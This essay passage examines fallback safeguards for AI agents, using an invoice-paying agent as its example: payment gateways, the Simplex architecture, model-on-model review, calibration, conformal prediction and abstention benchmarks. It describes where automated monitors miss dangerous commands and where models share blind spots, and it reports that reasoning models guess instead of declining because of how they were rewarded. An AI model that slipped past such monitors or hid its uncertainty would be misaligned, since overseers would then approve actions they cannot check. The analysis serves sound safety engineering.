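AWS sells a gateway of the kind Brooker describes, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* still recommends starting with external limits and having a person make the final decision on high-consequence actions, including financial transactions. A company should then relax the requirement for a human decision on one type of operation at a time, as its records show that the agent's recommendations match the human decisions. AWS also warns that reviewers who must approve everything will start to do it by reflex.

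Amazon's practice is also mixed, since its engineers criticise human approval but the company keeps it for a smaller number of decisions. In December 2026 its chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, described a tool that uses mathematical proof to check what data an agent can reach. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that people at Amazon still approve defensive measures that could be intrusive. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after incidents involving AI-assisted changes.

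### A simple controller in reserve

A gateway can refuse a payment and leave the money where it is, but something still has to fly an aircraft after a safety system rejects a command. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a solution in a 2001 paper, which Foo summarises in a set of slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In this design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple one takes over before the complex one can make it unsafe.

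*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the basic idea with a sorting program. Engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or alter any. When it finishes, a small checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The answer is always correct and usually arrives quickly. This remains true if the unverified part is a person sorting by hand.

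In a moving machine, engineers often can't tell whether a single command is correct, so they check where it would lead. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers define the allowed states, such as an engine speed below a certain limit.
2. They build a simple controller and verify it thoroughly.
3. They work out the recovery region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can return the system to normal without leaving the allowed states on the way.
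4. While the complex controller runs, a monitor predicts the state that its next command would produce.
5. If that state is inside the recovery region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The recovery region has to be smaller than the set of allowed states. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain this with a car driving towards a wall. Every position short of the wall is allowed, but a car two feet away at 100 miles per hour is going to crash whatever its brakes do. If the car is at distance d and speed v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, it can stop in time only if

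v² / (2a) ≤ d.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 56 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second must also allow for the 3 metres the car travels between checks. It should therefore apply the brakes about 59 metres before the point where the car must stop, when nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which an automatic system saved a student pilot's life. The student passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Here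 the computer was the fallback for an unreliable human controller. Sha makes the same point about a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, but engineers can design the pump so that no sequence of button presses delivers a lethal dose.

The simple controller can be less capable than the one it replaces because it only has to maintain or restore safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. For example, the Boeing 777's normal flight software optimises control for a wide range of conditions, while its backup uses older control laws that Boeing developed for the 747.

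Sha also had an argument for spending money on a simple backup instead of on several full versions of the same program. In his model, the chance that a program works throughout some fixed period is

R = e^(−C/E),

where C is the program's complexity and E is the effort that went into developing it. Take a program with C = 1 and E = 10. It works with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. If three teams share that effort and each write a full version, each version works only 74% of the time. A majority vote between them is right about 83% of the time, which is worse than the single program. Now suppose the company spends half the effort on the full program and half on a backup that is a tenth as complex. The full program fails 18% of the time and the backup 2%, so both fail only about 0.4% of the time.

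The last figure assumes that the two programs fail independently and that a perfect test detects when the first has gone wrong. Sha acknowledged that neither assumption is easy to satisfy in practice. Engineers also have to ensure that a fault in the complex program can't corrupt the simple one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that runs both programs on one chip but strictly separates their memory and communication. All this adds cost and components that can fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against the architecture when a simple controller could do the whole job.

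### What a machine can check

Simplex needs a property that a program can test, such as whether a list is in order or a payment is below €5,000. But if the illustrative company asks its agent which suppliers to drop, there is no formula that a monitor could use to check whether the advice is good. There is also no recovery region, because nobody can calculate how bad the advice may get before it is too late to recover.

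Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints, such as a capacity limit, from semantic ones, which concern the meaning of an output. Programs can enforce many structural constraints exactly, but semantic ones are much harder to enforce. Because a language model's failures are often semantic, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex and similar methods to language-model agents an open question.

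*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for agents that change a company's cloud systems. The gate can reliably block a change that hasn't gone through the required approval process, but there is still some chance that the approvers misjudged a change they approved. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe, because nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. That seems right for agents with broad tasks, though a single cap on payment size may be enough when the only serious risk is a large payment.

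Sometimes a company can replace a question of judgement with one that a machine can check. The invoice agent might have to decide whether a supplier delivered the goods. The gateway can't verify that, but it can require a delivery note with a matching order number. This rule is easy to enforce, but it relies on the warehouse worker who signed the note. If he signs without counting the boxes and some are missing, the company will pay for goods it never received, even though every check passed.

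### One model checking another

For judgements that no fixed rule can capture, a company can have a second model review the first one's actions. The second model doesn't get tired, and it is fast enough to review every action before it happens. The Next Web reports that Google Cloud already has AI agents do routine cybersecurity work at machine speed while people oversee them without approving each action.

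Coding agents are the best-known example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, on several of its plans, an automated check would replace manual approval of each action. The company said that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests. According to Hyrax, the human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check did as well late in a session as at the start, while people did worse because of approval fatigue.

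That is a large difference, even though Anthropic was testing its own product. But the automated check still let 116 dangerous commands through. A fair comparison would also count how often it blocked harmless commands, since a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. The testers were also doing the job that Brandwine thinks people do badly. A person who looked at ten unusual payments a day might do much better than one who clicks through hundreds of prompts.

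OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Sessions that use it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, but judging how well it works requires knowing how many bad actions it catches. If nearly all actions were safe, an excellent reviewer would approve almost as many as one that approved everything without checking.

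The main objection is common-cause failure, since similar models may share blind spots. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that using one model to supervise another assumes the supervisor still provides useful information when the supervised model is wrong. Recent studies give reasons to doubt that assumption.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The errors of real models were correlated, and the correlation was substantially higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Some of this correlation may arise because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on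 one model to review another's work can miss the errors they share.

Using a reviewer model from another developer should help, but perhaps less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. A preliminary analysis in the paper suggested that a different internal design might not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

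*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models that grade written work with decision models, a cheaper kind of automated judge. The two kinds were often wrong on the same judgments. One decision model's vendor warns that it may read negation too literally, but language models explicitly told to watch for this repeated nearly all its confident errors. Possible causes of the overlap include shared training data and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers, but the study couldn't separate them.

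Automated review can still be useful. But Anthropic's testers were looking for dangerous commands, and detecting an ordinary-looking invoice from the wrong supplier is a very different task, so the illustrative company would have to audit a sample of the payments that both models approved. It would also help to give the reviewer different evidence. A second model that reads the same blurred scan will probably misread it too, while one that also compares the invoice with the supplier's past bills is more likely to detect a problem.

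A program can detect some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes that a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. So a program can ask the agent whether a document is an invoice, ask separately whether it is a credit note, and hold the payment if both answers are yes. This check won't catch a model that consistently mistakes credit notes for invoices, because its answers don't contradict each other.

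### Models that a person can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid much of this trouble by not using an opaque model. Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then explaining its decisions, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Nobody would need the original if the second model imitated it perfectly. A second model that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

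Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data, and calls developers' common claim to the contrary a myth. Tabular data here means rows and columns where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income. A well-known example is the comparison with COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues produced a one-sentence rule that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The rule predicts another arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

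The short rule could still be unjust, because it treats young men more harshly than young women and arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. But a defendant's lawyer can see these problems and object to them in court, which is hard to do with a secret formula. Rudin proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well.

This argument is strong where it applies, and a company can test whether it applies by training both kinds of model on its own data. The illustrative company could use a readable rule to decide which invoices to hold:

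- the supplier's bank account changed in the last 30 days
- the amount is more than 20% above the order
- there is no delivery note

If the company found a bad payment that this rule had let through, a clerk could see why in a minute, and a manager could change one line.

People can still miss errors in a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at spotting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. A readable model helps more with investigating a known failure than with noticing a new one.

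The larger difficulty is that much of the work companies now give to AI isn't tabular. A scanned invoice is an image, and a supplier's email is free text. Rudin's paper described progress with images, including a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of birds from its training images. For language, no readable model is nearly as capable as the leading opaque ones. OpenAI's 2025 work on sparse circuits removed most of a model's internal connections to make it easier to follow, but the models were far smaller than OpenAI's best ones, and much of their computation remained unexplained. The recent findings that many individual neurons are understandable are encouraging, but Rudin wants a model whose whole decision a person can follow.

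A company can still apply part of the argument by using the opaque model for as little as possible. In the invoice example, the model could read the scan and fill in a form with the supplier, the amount, the order number and the type of document. The readable rule would then decide what to do with the form. The rule will still approve the payment if the model enters a credit note as an invoice, but a clerk can compare a form with a scan in a few seconds, which is much easier than judging whether an agent's whole plan makes sense. This works less well when the agent has to negotiate with a supplier or investigate a dispute, because a short form can't hold everything that matters.

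### Cases that remain after a stop

All these arrangements can leave cases that the automation can't resolve. The automatic system pulled the F-16 out of its dive, but it couldn't land the aircraft. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, when its reviewer rejects an action, the agent has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user. If the example gateway blocks a €40,000 payment for a new machine, the supplier won't ship it until a clerk or manager approves the payment.

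The person in that position has an easier job than someone who must catch errors as they happen. The system has already stopped, the money hasn't moved, and there are 300 cases a day to review instead of 10,000. But a company that leaves only the difficult cases to people needs staff who can solve them, and it may need them urgently if a badly chosen limit stops the whole batch on the last day of the month.

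Some silent failures would still get past both the cap and the readable rule. For example, the model might enter a €400 credit note as an invoice with high confidence. A clerk would see the error only if a random audit picked it up or if the model could flag the entry as uncertain.

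## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

If the illustrative invoice agent flags a credit note as uncertain, a clerk can check it before any money moves. But every flag takes some of the clerk's time, so the agent shouldn't flag everything. A fallback used only when the agent flags a case needs a rule for when to flag, and applying that rule requires a decent estimate of the agent's chance of error. The rule is easy to derive, but it is much less clear whether current models can supply the estimate.

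### When a handover pays

C. K. Chow of IBM worked out the basic rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed letters. In Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the machine can reject a pattern instead of naming it. In the version given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from rejecting.

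Suppose a wrong payment costs the example company €500 on average. A clerk can make a fresh decision from the documents for €5, and is wrong 2% of the time. Handing over an invoice then costs, on average,

€5 + 0.02 × €500 = €15.

If p is the agent's chance of error on an invoice, letting it pay costs p × €500 on average. Handing the invoice to a person costs €15, so it is cheaper when p exceeds 3%.

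More generally, let L be the loss from a wrong payment, c the cost of the clerk's time and h the clerk's error rate. The company should hand over when pL > c + hL, or

p > h + c/L.

Two of the three percentage points in the threshold come from the clerk's own mistakes. If a wrong payment cost €5,000, the threshold would fall only to 2.1%, and no loss, however large, could push it below 2%. It makes no sense to pay for a second decision that is more likely to be wrong than the first. (Whether clerks who rarely pay an invoice by hand would still be wrong only 2% of the time is a separate question.)

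### The trade-off between errors and handovers

Suppose the company's 10,000 daily invoices fall into four groups, and the agent's stated risk is exactly right for each. It has a 0.01% chance of error on 8,000 of them, 0.1% on 1,800, 1.5% on 160 and 12.5% on the last 40. That makes ten wrong payments a day, and half of them come from the 40 riskiest invoices.

| Hand over invoices with a risk of | Invoices handed over | Agent's wrong payments | Clerks' wrong payments | Daily cost |
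|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 10 | 0 | €5,000 |
| 12.5% | 40 | 5 | 0.8 | €3,100 |
| 1.5% or more | 200 | 2.6 | 4 | €4,300 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,000 | 0.8 | 40 | €30,400 |

Handing over 40 invoices, or 0.4% of the day's work, halves the agent's errors and gives the lowest total cost, as the 3% rule predicts. Handing over more continues to reduce the agent's errors but raises the total cost. The last row probably overstates the clerks' errors, since they would make fewer mistakes on easy invoices, but even with perfect clerks that option would cost €10,400 a day.

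Researchers call this approach selective prediction. A system's coverage is the share of cases it handles itself. An error rate means little without the coverage. For example, a software supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent errs on only one in 10,000 of the invoices it handles itself, and not mention that the agent passes a fifth of all invoices to clerks.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases the machine rejects at each threshold. In the example, going from 200 handovers to 40 gives the agent another 160 invoices with a 1.5% risk each, which adds 2.4 wrong payments. The company can work this out without checking any payments, but the result is only accurate if the stated risks are. If those risks are too low, the calculation will keep underestimating the number of wrong payments.

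### When the stated risk is wrong

Suppose the agent reports a 1% risk for a group of invoices on which it is wrong 10% of the time. Since 1% is below the threshold, it pays them without sending them to a clerk. Each one costs the company an expected €50, when a clerk could have decided it for €15.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. The company could likewise set a lower threshold for credit notes, but only if it already knew the agent was overconfident about them.

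Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(correct | stated confidence is q) = q

for every value of q, so it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. To measure calibration, testers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more.

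A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group of cases. Suppose the agent reports a 1% risk of error on each of 1,000 invoices and gets ten of them wrong, which is perfect calibration overall. Fifty of the invoices come from the firm in Poland that the company has just bought, and five of the ten errors are among them. The error rate is 10% on the Polish invoices and about 0.5% on the other 950. The company can't see this difference in the overall figure, so it has to check calibration separately for each group that might differ.

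Calibration isn't enough for a handover rule. An agent that gets one in 1,000 invoices wrong and reports a 0.1% risk for each is perfectly calibrated but never hands anything over. The risk estimates also have to be higher for the invoices the agent gets wrong. Researchers call this discrimination, and often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. That chance is 50% for a model whose confidence carries no information and 100% for one that ranks every success above every failure.

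Developers can estimate a language model's confidence by asking it, by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could give fairly well calibrated probabilities when asked in the right way. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after its initial training, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

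### Choosing between the agent and the clerk

Using the 3% threshold means assuming that a clerk is equally reliable on every invoice. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained a model to either make a prediction or pass the case to a person, taking into account where that person was likely to go wrong. In experiments on criminal justice and health records with simulated decision-makers, this method, which they called learning to defer, could make the whole system more accurate and less biased than passing on cases based only on the model's uncertainty.

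In the cost rule, h now varies from one invoice to the next. On a badly blurred scan, the agent might have a 10% chance of error and a clerk 12%. Handing it over would cost €65 on average, against €50 for letting the agent decide, so the company should do neither and ask the supplier for a clean copy. On a bill for building work, a clerk who talks to the site foreman every week might have a 0.5% chance of error, against 2.5% for the agent. A handover would then cost €7.50 on average and the agent's decision €12.50, so the clerk should get the invoice even though the agent's risk is below 3%.

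Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train a model, in one step, both to answer and to defer to a human expert. The model has an output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Each training example raises the output for the correct answer, and also raises the defer output if the human expert got that example right. They proved that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible deferral rule.

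To train an agent when to defer, however, developers need records of what people decided on the same kind of case, along with the correct answers. The illustrative company has years of clerks' decisions, all from the time when clerks handled every invoice. If the experienced clerks have since left or lost practice, the agent will have learned when to defer from the decisions of a more skilled team than the company now has.

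### A guarantee for familiar cases

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being well calibrated. It turns the model's output into a list of possible answers and ensures that the correct one is on the list at least, say, 99% of the time. To apply it to document types, the company would:

1. Have clerks establish the correct type of 999 past documents.
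2. Give each document a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct type.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For each new document, list every type that scores 0.93 or less, meaning every type to which the model assigns a probability of at least 7%.

If "invoice" is the only type on the list, the agent carries on. If the model assigns 80% to "invoice" and 15% to "credit note", both are on the list and a clerk decides.

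The guarantee holds if the new document comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, because the score of its correct type is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are above the cut-off, so the correct type is missing from the list at most 1% of the time. For n checked documents and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

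The 99% guarantee is strong for so little work, but it is an average over all documents. If 1% of the company's documents are credit notes, the method could misread every one as an invoice and still meet the guarantee. The company could set a separate cut-off for credit notes, but it would need at least 99 checked credit notes to get the same guarantee for them.

Free text is harder because nobody can list all the possible answers. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They sampled several answers to a question, measured how similar the answers were, and used conformal prediction to decide when the model should abstain. This kept the rate of wrong answers within the chosen limit on several sets of questions.

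All of this assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. The assumption fails when the first Polish invoice arrives, or when a forger keeps sending whatever got through last time.

### Why unfamiliar cases are the hardest

One might hope that a model's confidence would at least fall when it meets something strange. It doesn't have to, and a very simple classifier shows why. Suppose it measures one feature of a document, x, and computes its confidence that the document is an invoice as

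1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

The classifier's training documents all had x between −2 and 2. Its confidence is 98.2% at x = 2 and rises to 99.995% at x = 5, even though a document with x = 5 is unlike anything in the training data. The formula measures how far a document is from the border between the two types and doesn't account for how far it is from the training data.

Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network almost always makes high-confidence predictions on inputs far from its training data. The same year, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested many methods of estimating uncertainty on data that they made progressively less like the training data. Every method's estimates got worse as the data changed, and good calibration on familiar data didn't reliably carry over. Today's language models are much larger than the models in these studies, and it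 is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar for a model trained on trillions of words. But the people who set the confidence threshold for sending a case to a human still have no checked cases of a kind that hasn't arrived yet.

Average results are therefore a poor guide to safety when conditions change, as Dai and colleagues argue. They cite a Waymo recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let the cars pass stopped school buses. That situation is too rare to affect an average much, but a child could die in it. They would let a system act more independently only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person the problem goes to.

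An ordinary program outside the model can also signal that an error is likely. It can detect that an invoice is in a new language, or that the supplier has no payment history, and send the invoice to a clerk regardless of the confidence the agent reports. This only works for kinds of novelty that somebody anticipated, but it is very inexpensive.

### Do reasoning models decline when they should?

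Language models can also signal doubt by not answering. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *AbstentionBench*, which gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made some questions by deleting necessary information from maths and science problems. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for the missing detail or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

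Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size barely helped, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were better at solving problems, but their abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics. When a problem was missing information, they often made up that information and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer generally raised its accuracy but made its abstention no better or worse.

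The models' written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were still definite, so some of the doubt didn't reach the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but fail to decline when it can't.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward used in training. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can never hurt. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made the same complaint about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and proposed taking points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, a model that is right with probability q gains from answering only when

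q − k(1 − q) > 0, or q > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The invoice agent should be at least 97% sure, which requires a k of about 32.

AbstentionBench is good evidence that training for correct answers can harm a model's ability to decline, but weaker evidence that reasoning itself does the harm. Both reasoning models learned mainly by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. The automatic judge used to identify abstentions matched human labels 88% of the time. The models are also all old now. A simple instruction describing when not to answer improved abstention considerably, without much increasing how often the models declined questions they should have answered. This suggests the problem is easier to correct than the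 headline result implies.

### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of factual knowledge, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model may answer or decline. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

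wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out the questions the model got right. So a rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time and declined or answered in part the other half. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

Rates vary widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable overall than GPT-6 Astra but more prone to guess, with a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same report gave a rate of 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2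 Sol.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With that and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate, one can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
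| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers far more questions correctly than Argon, but it also gives six times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on what an error costs. If a person handled each unanswered question for €15 and each wrong answer cost €500, as in the invoice example, 100 questions would cost €1,750 with Argon and €6,135 with Fable. Fable would be cheaper only if a wrong answer cost less than about four times as much as a handover. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises it on average whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. That standard is far too lenient for paying invoices.

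The comparison shows how a company could pick the wrong model for its fallback by choosing the one at the top of the table, although these questions are about facts, which an invoice agent can look up.

### Can developers train the ability?

A low rate doesn't by itself prove that a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But if Argon had declined half the questions at random, the other half would have been a fair sample, and it got about 96% of those right. Argon would then have to be far more accurate overall than Fable, which got 79% right. It is much more likely that Argon mostly declined the questions it would have got wrong.

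The hallucination rate has also fallen very quickly within one family of models, Google's Gemini. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was then 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate in September as 15%. The later figure of 4% isn't comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or public and added new ones.

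The last of these improvements came with a drop in correct answers. Argon answered 50% of the older questions correctly, five points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its wrong answers fell from about 22 in every 100 questions to about 7. For almost any company that has someone to hand the questions to, avoiding fifteen wrong answers is worth losing five right ones.

The spread is fairly strong evidence that developers can change how readily a model declines, and that refusals can target the questions it would otherwise get wrong. A drop from 88% to 15% in less than a year would be hard to explain if the models had no usable information about what they don't know. It isn't clear from the figures how Google did it, though, and part of the difference is a choice about when to answer. Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that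 longer reasoning can make a model less willing to decline, although one model is weak evidence.

The figures also don't show that the ability extends beyond questions of fact. A model could easily have learned to flag uncertainty about the capital of a province without learning to flag a payment it may have matched to the wrong order.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent has to estimate its chance of completing the whole job, because small risks add up. If each of twenty steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the job succeeds only 82% of the time. An agent that applied the 3% threshold to each step would never call a human, even though the whole job has an 18% chance of failing.

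The direct evidence on agents is less encouraging than the figures on factual questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If a company had such agents request human help only when their estimate fell below 50%, they would seldom do so.

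The estimates that agents made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than those they made when reviewing the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Perhaps agents are inclined to believe a plausible solution they have just produced. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was right. The illustrative company could easily do the same by having the model list what might be wrong with a payment before it estimates the risk.

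Another option is to have a separate model estimate whether the agent will succeed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, trains a small, interpretable model to predict success from a description of the agent's entire run, including both its overall course and small fluctuations within it. On eight benchmarks, its estimates were better calibrated than those of strong existing methods and distinguished successes from failures more accurately. The record of the run helped predict success even when the agent's own stated confidence was unreliable.

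*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) looks for the same information inside the model. It averages the model's internal activity over the points where the agent chooses an action, compresses the result to 64 numbers and trains a simple classifier on them. The agents use small open models to do programming tasks, and automatic tests check whether they succeeded. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see this internal activity, so it would have to rely on the record of the run.

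Both methods learn from runs that someone has marked as successes or failures, so they may be less reliable in conditions those runs don't cover. Salesforce lists transferability and generalisation among the strengths of its approach. These matter more for a fallback than a better average score, because the company processing invoices can already estimate the risk on familiar ones by counting past mistakes.

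### A test under changed conditions

A company can test how well its own trigger works on unfamiliar cases by holding back some kinds of cases when it sets the threshold. The illustrative company would set the agent's threshold using invoices from only some countries, suppliers and document types. It would then run the agent on the other kinds and have clerks check a random sample of the payments the agent didn't flag. Repeating this with different kinds held back would show how badly the threshold fails on new kinds of invoices, both on average and at worst.

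This takes far less work than proving that an agent almost never fails. If the true error rate among unflagged Polish invoices is 10%, checking 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. By the rule of three, 100 checks without a mistake put the rate below 3% with about 95% confidence. To pass, the agent would have to keep the error rate among unflagged invoices below 3% in every new group without flagging everything, because a handful of clerks couldn't review 5,000 invoices flagged in one morning.

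The same kind of test would show whether Google has trained a general ability or a habit of declining factual questions. Testers could give Argon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ordinary office jobs that have become impossible or unsafe to finish because of a fault the models aren't told about, such as a missing page in a scan, two renamed columns in a database, or a currency feed that stopped updating last week. They would have to write the jobs after the models' release, so that no developer could have trained on them, and mix them with similar jobs that can be finished. If Argon stopped at the right jobs while the other models carried on, the ability would be general, and the case for relying on a model to call for help would be much stronger. If Argon carried on as often as the other models, its 4% would apply to little beyond quiz questions.

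## Can a person step in well after the system has been running by itself?

Suppose the illustrative invoice agent stops at the right payment and sends it to a clerk. The clerk has spent a year watching the agent get nearly everything right and hasn't paid an invoice by hand in months, but must now handle one of the few cases the agent couldn't. Psychologists have worried about this kind of handover for more than forty years, though most of their evidence comes from industrial plants, cockpits and cars.

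### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the people who run industrial processes. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, starts with designers who think of operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Because the designers can't automate everything, the operators keep the remaining tasks, which are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

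Taking over requires skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched the system for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

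Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

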